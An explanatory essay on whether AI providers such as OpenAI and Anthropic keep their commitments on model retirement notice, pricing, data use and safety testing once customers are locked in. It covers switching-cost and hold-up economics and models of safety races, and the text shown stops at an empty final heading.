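# Do AI providers keep their safety and access commitments once customers depend on them?

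## What have AI providers promised, and what counts as breaking a promise?

AI providers are companies that build large AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their customers range from individuals with a monthly subscription to firms and government agencies whose software depends on a model. To win customers and reassure governments and the public, providers say in advance how long a model will stay available, how much warning they will give before a price rise, what they will do with the text customers send in, and how they will test a powerful model before releasing it.

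A commitment here is any public promise about safety or access, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Commitments matter most after a customer has built its work around one provider, because leaving is then expensive and the provider has less to lose by going back on its word. How much this concern applies to AI depends on economics, law, what the companies have done since making their commitments, and exactly what they said. Their statements differ widely, and some appear in documents that carry much more weight than others.

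### How customers use AI models, and who can change what

The simplest arrangement is a chat subscription, in which the provider decides which models its app offers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, older models disappeared from a consumer's account as soon as the new one arrived. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that there was no transition period. After complaints, OpenAI restored one of the old models, GPT-4o, for paying users.

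Developers mostly use an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives answers. Each request specifies a model, often down to a dated version, so the software is better protected against sudden model changes. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would finally retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the API unchanged for the time being. But the provider still decides when to shut down each version, what to charge for it and which settings it accepts. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's current list of retirements, includes three settings that govern how a model picks its words. Anthropic removed them from the October 2026 API version, and requests that use them under that version return an error. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud platform may also face different retirement dates, because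 those companies set their own.

A growing number of companies build agents into their software. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and company data. These companies may depend on the provider for much more than the model, because the provider can also host the stored instructions, the tests and the software that connects the steps. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that in June 2026 the company told developers it would close Agent Builder, a product for assembling agents, on 30 November. OpenAI's stored prompts and its platform for testing models would close on the same day.

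Some developers release models with open weights, meaning they publish the numbers that training produces so that anyone can download and run the model. These developers can stop issuing new versions or put a stricter licence on the next one, but they cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's server or add a safeguard to it later.

Switching cost is the money, time, data and performance a customer loses by moving to another provider. Some of it is engineering work, and some is a loss the customer cannot recover. For example, a firm that has fine-tuned an OpenAI model (trained it further on the firm's own examples) has a version that runs only on OpenAI's service, and OpenAI shuts that version down along with the underlying model. Even customers that stay with the same provider have to retest their software whenever the provider retires a model, which is why notice periods matter so much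 to developers.

Lock-in occurs when switching providers would cost a customer so much that it stays even when a rival offers better terms. Suppose a firm would save $20,000 a year with a rival but would have to spend $100,000 rewriting and retesting its software. It will stay unless it expects the saving to last more than five years. Its current provider can therefore somewhat worsen the service or raise the price without losing the firm as a customer.

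### What the promises cover and whom they protect

Promises about price are the easiest to check because the customers they protect also pay the bill and will notice an unannounced increase. In its *Terms of Use* (2026) for individual users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice before it raises a subscription price. The promise doesn't limit how high the price can go, but an increase takes effect only at the next renewal so that the customer can cancel first.

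Access commitments cover who may use a service, on what terms, and how much notice customers get of changes. OpenAI promises, on its page about retiring API models, at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months' for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Customers notice when a provider breaks these commitments because their software stops working.

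Data promises also protect customers, but customers can rarely check whether the provider keeps them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, which apply to business customers, bar the company from training its models on their content. If Anthropic trained on it anyway, a customer would have little chance of finding its own text in a model with billions of parameters. Customers have to rely on audits, leaks or the provider's word.

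Safety commitments are promises to test, secure, limit or hold back AI systems to prevent harm, often to people who are not customers. Companies have made two prominent sets of these promises to governments. In the first, from July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the Biden administration, among other things, to have internal and external testers examine their models before release, to guard unreleased weights against theft and to report their models' limitations publicly. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the announcement in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). According to the full text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, promises about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the company's current best, and the companies intend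 the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects comes into force.

The other set came from a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies made commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each company also promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

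Being a potential victim of catastrophic AI misuse does not make someone a party to these commitments. Most potential victims have no contract with the provider and no way to find out that it skipped a test. A customer might even gain from the skipped test by getting a stronger model sooner.

Some promises benefit both customers and the public, such as a promise to publish reports on a model's limitations. Promises to the two groups can also conflict. A provider that shuts down a dangerous model overnight may let down its customers to keep a promise to the public. OpenAI, for example, gives developers notice before a shutdown, but allows itself to act faster when safety or compliance concerns call for it.

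### The forms a promise can take

A contract term binds both sides while it stands, but most terms of service let the provider change them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, let the company revise its terms or published prices, or end the agreement, with 30 days' notice. Changes did not apply retroactively, so a later version that allowed training on customers' text would presumably not have covered text sent before the change. Anthropic now promises to email customers when it updates its commercial terms.

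OpenAI's terms are similar. Individual users get 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them. All other changes take effect when posted, and a user who objects must stop using the service. Businesses have a separate agreement, but OpenAI's *Service terms*, a web page dated 13 November 2026, override it wherever the two conflict. If an update materially reduces what the services can do, a business customer has five business days to decide whether to terminate. That clause was still in force in August 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a copy kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. Five days is hardly enough to test a replacement, let alone move to one, so this right is least useful to customers who depend heavily on the service.

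Large buyers can sometimes get better terms. In a 2024 contract for US government customers, OpenAI agreed that later material changes to its policies would apply only if the customer accepted them, although starting to use a new service counted as acceptance.

A company writes its own published policies and can change them without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their notice periods for retiring models as policies on documentation pages. Most detailed safety promises are also policies of this kind, set out in frontier safety frameworks. These frameworks state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the twelve frameworks available in early 2025. Eight include conditions for halting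 deployment, seven include conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for later updates. Allowing updates is reasonable in a field where the tests themselves are new and a threshold may soon look badly chosen, but it also means that a company can weaken its framework without violating it.

Companies have also made pledges to governments, but the White House and Seoul texts both describe their commitments as voluntary, and neither sets a penalty. Under the Seoul text, a company may change its approach but must say so publicly and give its reasons. A signatory that quietly weakened its framework would therefore break the pledge, even if the framework itself allowed the change.

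Executives also make promises in passing. In August 2025, after the outcry over GPT-4o, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote on social media that if the company ever retired the model, "we will give plenty of notice", as Willison recorded. Under OpenAI's current terms for individual users, those terms are the entire agreement about the service, so a remark like this is not part of the contract, though it might still matter under consumer law.

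How binding a promise is has little to do with how much is at stake. Thirty days' notice of a subscription price increase is a contract term, while the promise to withhold a model that might help someone build a biological weapon rests on pledges and policies.

### Five outcomes

Once a company has made a commitment, one of five things can happen to it.

1. Kept: the situation that the promise covers arose, and the company did what it had said.
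2. Revised openly before it applied: the company announced the change, and what it was changing, before any case arose under the old wording.
3. Revised quietly: the company altered or removed the wording without telling the people who relied on it.
4. Breached while in force: the company acted against the wording while that wording still stood.
5. Never specific enough to test: no conduct would clearly count as breaking it.

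A reversal is any withdrawal or weakening of a commitment, whether by open revision, quiet revision or breach. Tightening a promise is a revision but not a reversal. Whether a company has broken a promise also depends on the promise's scope. Under the White House text, a company could release a model weaker than its current best without outside testing and still keep its commitment. Observers can learn little from a promise to halt at a certain threshold until a model reaches it, because until then keeping the promise requires no sacrifice from the company.

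Promises of notice before a model retires are easy to check because the dates are public. In autumn 2024, Anthropic promised in *Model Deprecations* to give at least six months' notice for publicly released models, except those in its oldest family. By October 2025, the same page, now titled *Model deprecations*, gave the minimum as 60 days without mentioning the change. Unless Anthropic told customers some other way, that is a quiet revision. It has kept the shorter promise since. Developers had 61 days to move off Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2026, and those using Claude Opus 4.5 are getting 60.

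On 13 August 2025 Anthropic gave users about eleven weeks' notice that it would retire its Claude Sonnet 3.5 models. Anthropic broke its promise if the six-month wording was still on its website that day, but if the new wording had already replaced it, Anthropic gave a couple of weeks more notice than it had promised. Outsiders can only tell which wording applied if somebody archived the page at the right time.

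OpenAI appears to be breaching its commitment to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models. That minimum was in place by August 2026. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027, three months later, and gave no safety or compliance reason. By the end of October, a developer had complained on OpenAI's community forum of a shutdown "without required notice". As of early December 2026, OpenAI could still move the date to mid-April or later, so the breach is not yet complete. If OpenAI had told developers in September that all future notices might be as short as three months, the same shutdown would have followed an open revision of the commitment. Developers would have had no more time to migrate, but they would have known about the new rule before it affected them.

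Altman's "plenty of notice" is one of the promises that nobody can test, because he gave no number of days. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT on 29 January 2026 and retired the model on 13 February, fifteen days later. Many users would not call that plenty, but they cannot show that it broke the promise. OpenAI has specified periods for other models, setting 90 days for retiring o3 from ChatGPT and 30 days for GPT-4.5 in its *Model Release Notes* for May 2026.

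## Why would a firm break its word to customers who cannot easily leave?

Since at least the 1980s, economists have studied how firms treat customers who cannot easily leave. They usually had banks, airlines and computer makers in mind, and most of their models are about prices. In the simplest model, lock-in costs customers nothing because firms compete so hard to win them. That result depends on conditions that often don't hold, and it gives customers less reassurance about promises than about prices.

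### Cheap at first, expensive later

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the field, contains the standard model of how firms price when customers face switching costs. Two identical firms sell a service in two periods, and neither can commit in the first period to a price for the second. Suppose the service costs 4 to provide in each period, changing provider costs the customer 3, and the customer values the service at more than 7.

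In the second period, the rival firm will sell at cost, so a customer who switches pays 4 for the service and 3 to switch. The current provider can charge just under 7 without losing the customer, and makes a profit of 3. In the first period, both firms know that winning this customer will bring in 3 later, so they undercut each other until the price falls to 1, which is 3 below cost. The customer pays 1 and then 7, a total of 8, which is what two periods of service cost to provide. If the cost of service is *c* and the switching cost is *s*, the two prices are *c* − *s* and *c* + *s*, so the switching cost cancels out of the total.

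Customers get the early discount even if they don't foresee the price rise, because the firms foresee it and compete for them. But this only works if all the competing firms expect to raise their prices later. Suppose instead that every firm promises to charge 4 in both periods, and all but one mean it. The dishonest firm charges 3.90, wins the customer and then raises the price to 7. The customer has paid 10.90 for a service that cost 8, and the early discount of 0.10 hasn't made up for the later increase.

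Farrell and Klemperer note that the discount can also fall short because very low introductory prices attract people who take the bargain and never buy again, so firms may spend their expected profits on advertising instead. Even when the total price is fair, combining a low initial price with high later ones can distort what customers do. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of a printer that sells below cost but needs expensive ink. People buy a better printer than they need and then print too little.

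### Breaking a promise instead of raising the price

Farrell and Klemperer point out that a provider can also profit from locked-in customers by giving them worse service. A promise about notice or data is part of that service. The provider's choice between raising the price and breaking the promise depends largely on whether it is free to change the price.

Suppose a provider has promised to keep old model versions running. The service is worth 10 to a customer if the provider keeps the promise and 7.5 if it doesn't. Providing the basic service costs 4, and keeping the promise adds 2. Rivals make the same promise, keep it, and sell at their cost of 6. Switching still costs 3, so a customer who leaves pays a total of 9 for something worth 10, a gain of 1. To keep the customer, the current provider has to offer at least the same gain.

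| | Price | Provider's cost | Provider's profit | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider sets the price, keeps the promise | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Provider sets the price, breaks the promise | 6.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Price fixed at 6, provider keeps the promise | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Price fixed at 6, provider breaks the promise | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |

A provider that can set its own price keeps the promise, because the customer values it at 2.5, it costs only 2 to keep, and the provider can charge for it. If a contract fixes the price at 6, the provider earns nothing by keeping the promise and 2 by breaking it. The customer stays even when the promise is broken, because it comes out 1.5 ahead by staying and only 1 ahead by leaving. It would leave if switching cost less than 2.5, the value of the broken promise. So when the price is fixed at the level rivals charge, a provider can break any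 promise that is worth less to the customer than the cost of switching, without losing the customer.

The fixed price raises the customer's later gain from 1 to 1.5 but leaves the customer worse off overall. Firms compete for customers in advance by offering a discount equal to what each customer will later bring in, which is 3 without the fixed price and 2 with it. Including the discount, the customer gains 4 without the fixed price and 3.5 with it. A contract that covers price but not quality can therefore be worse for customers than no contract. Farrell and Klemperer call this the Principle of Negative Protection, a name they take from earlier work by Farrell and Carl Shapiro.

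*Optimal Contracts with Lock-In* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1989) studies customers who have to spend money setting up with a seller whose quality no court can verify. If the seller can observe how much they spent, the outcome can be efficient even without a long-term contract. If the seller cannot, long-term price contracts can do better than short-term ones, so the paper is not a general case against price guarantees. Even with long-term contracts, customers may still end up with poor quality, or with good quality and some needless switching.

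So far the customer has been able to tell when the provider broke its promise. If the customer can't tell, the provider can charge the full 9, skip the 2 it would have spent, and earn 5, so freedom to set the price no longer gives it a reason to keep the promise. Customers of AI services often can't tell. They typically pay a fixed price per token (a word or piece of a word), and *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses how the provider could misreport the number of tokens it generated. Economists call it moral hazard when one side can act against the other's interests without being seen. The paper's remedy is an audit by a trusted third party with access to the model's word probabilities. Safety testing is just as hard for customers to see, and switching costs make monitoring less useful to them in the model from *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026).

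The promises most at risk are therefore those about things customers can't easily check, in services whose prices are easy to check. A published price list adds to the risk because it applies to old and new customers alike, so a provider that raises prices to get more out of existing customers will put off new ones. Retiring old models sooner than promised saves the provider money and mainly hurts customers who already use them. Large buyers who negotiate their own prices are an exception, since the provider can charge them more without raising its list price.

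Competing with their own customers gives some AI providers another reason to worsen the service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a provider that sells API access to developers and also runs its own app. If the provider slows the developers' responses or holds back features, it gains users who move to its app but loses API revenue from developers who give up or go elsewhere. The temptation is greater when the provider's app is very profitable, and smaller when API prices are high or developers can leave easily. In the model, developers get equal service until their switching costs are high and worse service afterwards, a pattern Besanson calls "open early, closed late". Some good developers who foresee this never enter the market. The model has only one provider, though, and Besanson acknowledges that software for routing requests between several providers would weaken the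 effect.

### Hold-up, and why a provider might want to tie its own hands

Hold-up occurs when one party demands better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot recover elsewhere. Many firms may compete for a deal, but once one has won it and assets specific to the deal are in place, the winner has an advantage over the others. Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied contracts, called this change, which makes hold-up possible, the "fundamental transformation".

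*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the classic illustration. A publisher rents a printing press for $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off the investment costs $4,000. The only other local publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can plead hard times and push the rent down to almost $3,500, gaining nearly $2,000 a day. The owner will accept because nobody else offers more. Without a second publisher, the first could take up to $3,000 a day before the owner preferred to move the press elsewhere.

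The supplier can also pressure the customer for better terms. The press owner could claim that the press keeps breaking down or has become expensive to maintain, and the publisher would struggle to prove otherwise in court. The owner could even threaten to remove the press in breach of contract. A newspaper can't wait for a lawsuit to finish, so the threat works even if the publisher would eventually win. A company whose product stops working without a particular AI model is in much the same position.

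More detailed contracts help only up to a point. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. The agreement protected Fisher's investment in specialised machinery, but it also gave Fisher power over General Motors, so the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent. On Klein and colleagues' account, which later historians have disputed, demand for closed bodies then grew so fast that the formula became very generous to Fisher. Fisher also refused to build its plants next to General Motors' own, and General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

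Hold-up can also hurt the more powerful party, because the other side expects it. Klein and colleagues expect firms to make fewer specialised investments to avoid being "locked in", and to pay for standby facilities they would otherwise not need. Suppose a customer could spend 5 to integrate a provider's tools deeply into its product and save 8 as a result. If it expects the provider to then raise the price by 8, it won't integrate them. If the provider can bind itself to raise the price by no more than 2, the customer goes ahead and gains at least 1, and the provider gains up to 2.

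This is why a provider may sincerely want to make a commitment and later want to escape it. The commitment brings in business before the customer has built anything. Once the customer has built on the service, the 5 is spent, and the provider could take 6 more without driving the customer away. A promise the provider can revise at will does little to reassure a customer who sees this, so some sellers have looked for stronger ways to bind themselves, such as licensing a second supplier.

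The provider could instead pay the customer 5 in advance and remain free to raise the price. But some customers would take the money and leave, and few providers can afford to pay for everyone's integration work.

### What a reputation is worth

Even without an enforceable contract, a firm may keep its word because it wants to sell to people again. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this is enough. They assumed that courts enforce no promises and that customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses every future sale that depends on trust. A firm selling at the lowest competitive price will still always cheat, because it makes no profit on those sales and so loses nothing when they disappear. The firm has something to lose only if customers pay somewhat more than cost, a premium that Klein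 and Leffler compare to "protection money".

A firm will keep a promise if the future profit it would lose by breaking it exceeds the one-off gain from breaking it. Suppose breaking the promise would cost the firm a yearly profit of *P*, starting next year and growing at a rate *g*, and the interest rate is *r*. The value today of all that lost profit is

P/(1+r) + P(1+g)/(1+r)² + P(1+g)²/(1+r)³ + … = P/(r − g),

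as long as *g* is smaller than *r*. If the one-off gain is *G*, the firm keeps its promise when P/(r − g) > G.

If a firm has $10 million a year at stake and the interest rate is 10 percent, its reputation is worth $10 million / 0.10, or $100 million, in a mature market with no growth. If its profits are growing by 5 percent a year, its reputation is worth $10 million / (0.10 − 0.05), or $200 million. If breaking a promise would gain either firm $150 million, the growing firm keeps its word and the mature one doesn't, although they earn the same amount this year. Klein and Leffler likewise say that firms expecting growth need a smaller price premium to stay honest. But if a firm is desperate for cash and discounts the future at 20 percent a year, its reputation is worth only about $67 million, even with 5 percent growth.

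Lock-in weakens this mechanism because *P* includes only the profit the firm would lose. If $7 million of the mature firm's $10 million comes from customers who would stay regardless, only $3 million a year is at stake, and its reputation is worth $30 million. Lock-in makes customers more profitable, as in the two-period model, but a firm doesn't risk that profit by mistreating people who can't leave. It mostly risks losing business from new customers, who can still choose another firm. This gives a firm another reason to behave better while its market is growing.

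Klein and colleagues raise a similar worry about franchise chains. A chain that is still expanding has good reason to treat its existing franchisees fairly, because it needs to attract new ones. Once its growth is "complete", it might be tempted to terminate them all and take over their businesses. Klein and colleagues knew of no chain that had done this systematically, and thought the resale value of the brand was part of the reason.

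The prospect of growth does not deter a firm from breaking its word if new customers never hear what happened to earlier ones. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that cheating is more profitable when uninformed buyers keep arriving or when buyers forget past cheating. New customers are less likely to hear about an unannounced change, such as the one Anthropic appears to have made to its notice period.

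Reputation also fails to make a firm behave well if everyone knows when the relationship will end. The firm has no reason to behave well in the last period, so customers won't trust it then, which leaves it no reason to behave well in the period before, and so on back to the start. Trust can survive if nobody knows the end date. A company closing one product still has a reputational reason to treat its customers well, but only if they, or people they talk to, also buy its other products.

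In the basic version of this theory, customers are never deceived, because they know what the firm would gain by cheating. They either pay enough to keep it honest or expect poor quality. Klein and colleagues point out that surprises require uncertainty, and that a firm breaks its word unexpectedly when the gain turns out to be larger than its customers had estimated. Customers therefore have most reason to worry about a promise when keeping it suddenly becomes much more expensive.

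### When switching costs lower prices

Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs usually raise prices. When firms have to charge all their customers the same price, a large firm with many locked-in customers would rather keep its price high than compete for new customers. Its rivals then have less reason to cut their prices. Customers also respond less to discounts when they suspect that a low price now means a higher one later. However, Farrell and Klemperer acknowledge in their survey that they found no convincing evidence from real markets that switching costs raise profits, only support from laboratory experiments.

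Several later models give more mixed results. In a two-period model, firms don't compete for future business in the second period because the model ends there. Cabral (2012), in *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, removes this artificial ending by letting two firms compete forever. In every period, the current provider is tempted to charge its customer more, which Cabral calls harvesting. Both firms are also tempted to charge less, which he calls investing, because whoever wins the customer now will have the advantage in the next period.

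The table below gives a numerical example of the simplest case of Cabral's model. Customers' tastes change from period to period, and a customer may value either firm's service at up to $50 more than the other's. With no switching costs, both firms charge $50 above cost. The second column shows what a dollar earned next period is worth to the firms today, which is higher for more patient firms.

| Switching cost | Value today of next period's dollar | Current provider's price above cost | Rival's price above cost | Average price paid above cost |
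|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | any | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $30 | $0.20 | $56 | $36 | $48 |
| $90 | $0.20 | $68 | $8 | $56 |
| $90 | $0.50 | $50 | −$10 | $38 |

When switching costs $30, customers stay 60 percent of the time. The current provider's higher price and the rival's lower one roughly cancel out, and competition for future business lowers the average price slightly. When switching costs $90, customers stay 80 percent of the time, so most of them pay the higher price. If the firms are more patient, they compete so hard for future business that the average price falls well below $50, even when switching costs $90.

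Lower prices do not necessarily leave customers better off. In the $30 case, customers save $2 on average, but 40 percent switch each period and pay $30 each time. Cabral finds that a small switching cost benefits customers overall only if the firms value next period's dollar at more than about 75 cents. If most customers strongly prefer one firm, switching costs raise the average price unless the firms value that dollar at more than about 50 cents.

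In Cabral's model, firms can charge locked-in and new customers different prices, which an AI provider with a public price list mostly can't do. But Pearcy's model in *Bargains Followed by Bargains* doesn't allow different prices, and there too switching costs tend to lower prices if the costs are small or if many firms compete. Earlier single-price models mostly found that switching costs raise prices, so charging a single price doesn't determine the effect. The size of the switching cost, the number of serious rivals and how much the firms care about future business matter more.

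These later models don't include promises, and a firm could fund its low prices by cutting back on things it promised. If a customer would lose more by leaving than by putting up with a broken promise, the provider's restraint has to come from its ability to charge for keeping the promise, or from the business it would lose elsewhere by breaking it. Charging for the promise requires a flexible price and a customer who can check that it is kept. The provider will lose business elsewhere only if enough people are still free to choose and will find out what it did.

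## Does customer dependence weaken promises that protect the public?

Safety promises are harder to enforce than price promises, because they often protect outsiders and customers can rarely check them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how markets normally make products safer. Buyers pay less for a product they know is dangerous, and an accident damages the maker's reputation. But buyers of AI systems cannot assess a complex model, just as airline passengers cannot assess aviation software, and waiting for accidents to reveal the danger is a poor method if the first one might be irreversible. Askell and colleagues compare the harm to outsiders with the harm from faulty car brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the driver.

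The driver shares the danger, but a company that uses an AI model to answer customer emails faces almost none if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, where victims suffer harm that the developer doesn't pay for.

Even if customers do little to enforce safety promises, their ability to leave may still matter, because some harms fall on them and give them a reason to watch the provider.

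### How lock-in can reduce safety work

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Florian Burnat and Brittany Davidson model a provider, a business customer and a regulator. The provider first decides how far to let others inspect its product through documentation, test results and logs (auditability) and how much to do to make harm less likely (mitigation). The customer then decides whether to buy the product and how closely to monitor it in use. If harm occurs and there is evidence to prove it, the regulator fines the provider.

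The customer buys only if the provider's auditability meets a fixed minimum, such as a procurement standard. The provider meets that minimum exactly, because being more open costs money and makes a fine more likely. Its paperwork therefore looks the same whether it does a lot of mitigation or very little.

Monitoring costs the customer money, so it is only worthwhile if the customer can use what it finds, for instance to demand compensation or threaten to leave. Burnat and Davidson assume that a customer with evidence recovers a share δ/(1 + *s*) of its loss, where *s* is the switching cost and δ is the share it would recover if switching were free. If δ is 1, the customer recovers half its loss when *s* is 1 and a tenth when *s* is 9. The formula is a simplification, but *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, similarly describes how providers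 can offer non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility, while high switching costs leave business customers with few alternatives.

A higher switching cost leads the customer to monitor less. This produces less evidence, which makes fines rarer, so the provider does less mitigation.

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, harm has a 60 percent chance of occurring if the provider does nothing. Each 0.01 of mitigation lowers that chance by one percentage point. Mitigation costs so little that the socially optimal amount is 0.60, which eliminates the harm. The table gives their results for switching costs of 1 and 9. The rows for free and impossible switching come from solving the same equations.

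| Switching cost | Independent audit exposure | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Audit exposure is the additional threat of a fine that comes from inspectors who need neither the provider's permission nor the customer's help. If *m* is monitoring, *e* is mitigation and Δ is audit exposure, the equations are

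m = (0.6 − e) × exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + s)

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + m) + Δ

The first equation sets the cost of slightly more monitoring equal to its benefit, which is the chance of harm times the extra chance of proving it times the share of the loss that the customer recovers. The 0.2 is the auditability floor. The second equation sets the cost of slightly more mitigation equal to the fines it saves. Part of that saving arises because the customer monitors a safer product less closely, and dividing by 1 + *m* accounts for this.

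As *s* grows without limit, the right-hand side of the first equation shrinks to zero, so the customer stops monitoring. With no audits, the second equation then gives

e = 1 − exp(−0.2) = 1 − 0.819 = 0.181

When switching is free, *s* is 0. If we guess that *m* = 0.15, the second equation gives *e* = 1 − 0.705/1.15 = 0.387, since exp(−0.35) is 0.705. The first equation then gives *m* = (0.6 − 0.387) × 0.705 = 0.150, which matches the guess.

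Making switching free instead of impossible raises mitigation from 0.18 to 0.39, about halfway to the social optimum of 0.60. Audits can close the remaining gap, and could close the whole gap without easier switching. An audit exposure of 0.42 is enough at any switching cost, because it raises mitigation to the optimum even if the customer never monitors anything. Burnat and Davidson caution that this requires real independence, since auditors and the companies they audit can share an interest in merely looking rigorous.

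### Whose harm the customer is watching for

The example generously assumes that customers can see how much mitigation the provider has done before they decide how closely to monitor. If they couldn't, the provider would gain nothing from reassuring them, and the division by 1 + *m* would drop out of the second equation. Mitigation with free switching would then be 0.32 instead of 0.39.

A more important assumption is that the customer suffers the whole harm. If it suffers only a tenth, its benefit from monitoring also falls to a tenth, which has the same effect as raising *s* from 0 to 9. So a customer with no switching cost that bears a tenth of the harm gets only 0.23 of mitigation from the provider. If all the harm falls on outsiders, the customer doesn't monitor, and mitigation is 0.18 whatever the switching cost.

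In the theoretical model, lock-in weakens safety only by discouraging customers from protecting themselves, which limits what the model implies about promises to the public. Outsiders benefit from customers' precautions when the same fault threatens both groups, as with car brakes. A faulty medical AI might harm patients and expose the hospital that uses it to lawsuits, so the hospital has good reason to watch it. Few customers have a similar reason to check whether an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon.

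Customers may also pay the provider to guard against ordinary faults. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a single provider whose customers compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use the same model in their chatbots. When a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the harm rather than the provider. The provider still gains from making the model safer, because agencies will pay more for access. But it may invest too little, since bargaining leaves part of the gain with the agencies. Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophes.

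Both models have only one provider, so no competitor can overtake it while it spends time on safety. Many researchers consider this kind of competition the central problem for catastrophic risks.

### Why a provider with captive customers might be more careful

Customers can leave a provider over its caution as well as its carelessness. Suppose a provider delays a model for three months to run more tests, and a rival's newer model would save a customer $40,000 in that time. The customer would leave if switching cost $10,000 but wait if it cost $100,000. In the second case, lock-in lets the provider keep its safety promise without losing the customer.

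The people who run AI companies say they feel this pressure. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances. At least one of them always takes it as far as a monopolist would, and often further.

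The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner. Its value to each losing team depends on that team's "enmity" towards the winner: 1 if enmity is 0, and 0 if enmity is 1.

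Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.3 and have almost a 30 percent chance of success. If enmity is 1, a win by the leader is worth nothing to the second team, so it takes that chance. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70 percent.

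If enmity is only 0.5, letting the leader win at a safety level of 0.6 is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the second team. The second team gains nothing by overtaking, so the leader can stay at 0.6. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

More rivals usually raise the chance of disaster, because the leader's advantage over the next team tends to be smaller. If enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.9, the average chance of disaster is 70 percent with two teams and 85 percent with five. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, since it would win anyway.

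The model does not include customers, but lock-in could make a provider safer in two ways. A provider that keeps most of its customers after falling behind has less to lose by coming second, which resembles lower enmity in the model. Revenue from locked-in customers could also fund a larger technical lead. Askell and colleagues likewise think that a company far ahead of its nearest rival has less reason to trade safety for speed.

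Revenue from captive customers might also help safety more directly, by giving firms more resources to spend on it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. But Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that it can also make the technology safer when there are few firms, because they have room to pursue both aims.

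Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competition itself encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better. Unsafe choices added to a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers attribute much of the unsafe behaviour to early momentum, the opponent's choices, fear of falling behind and participants' attitudes to risk. The participants had no customers, so the experiment can't show whether customer lock-in would have reduced their risk-taking.

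### Lock-in as a prize

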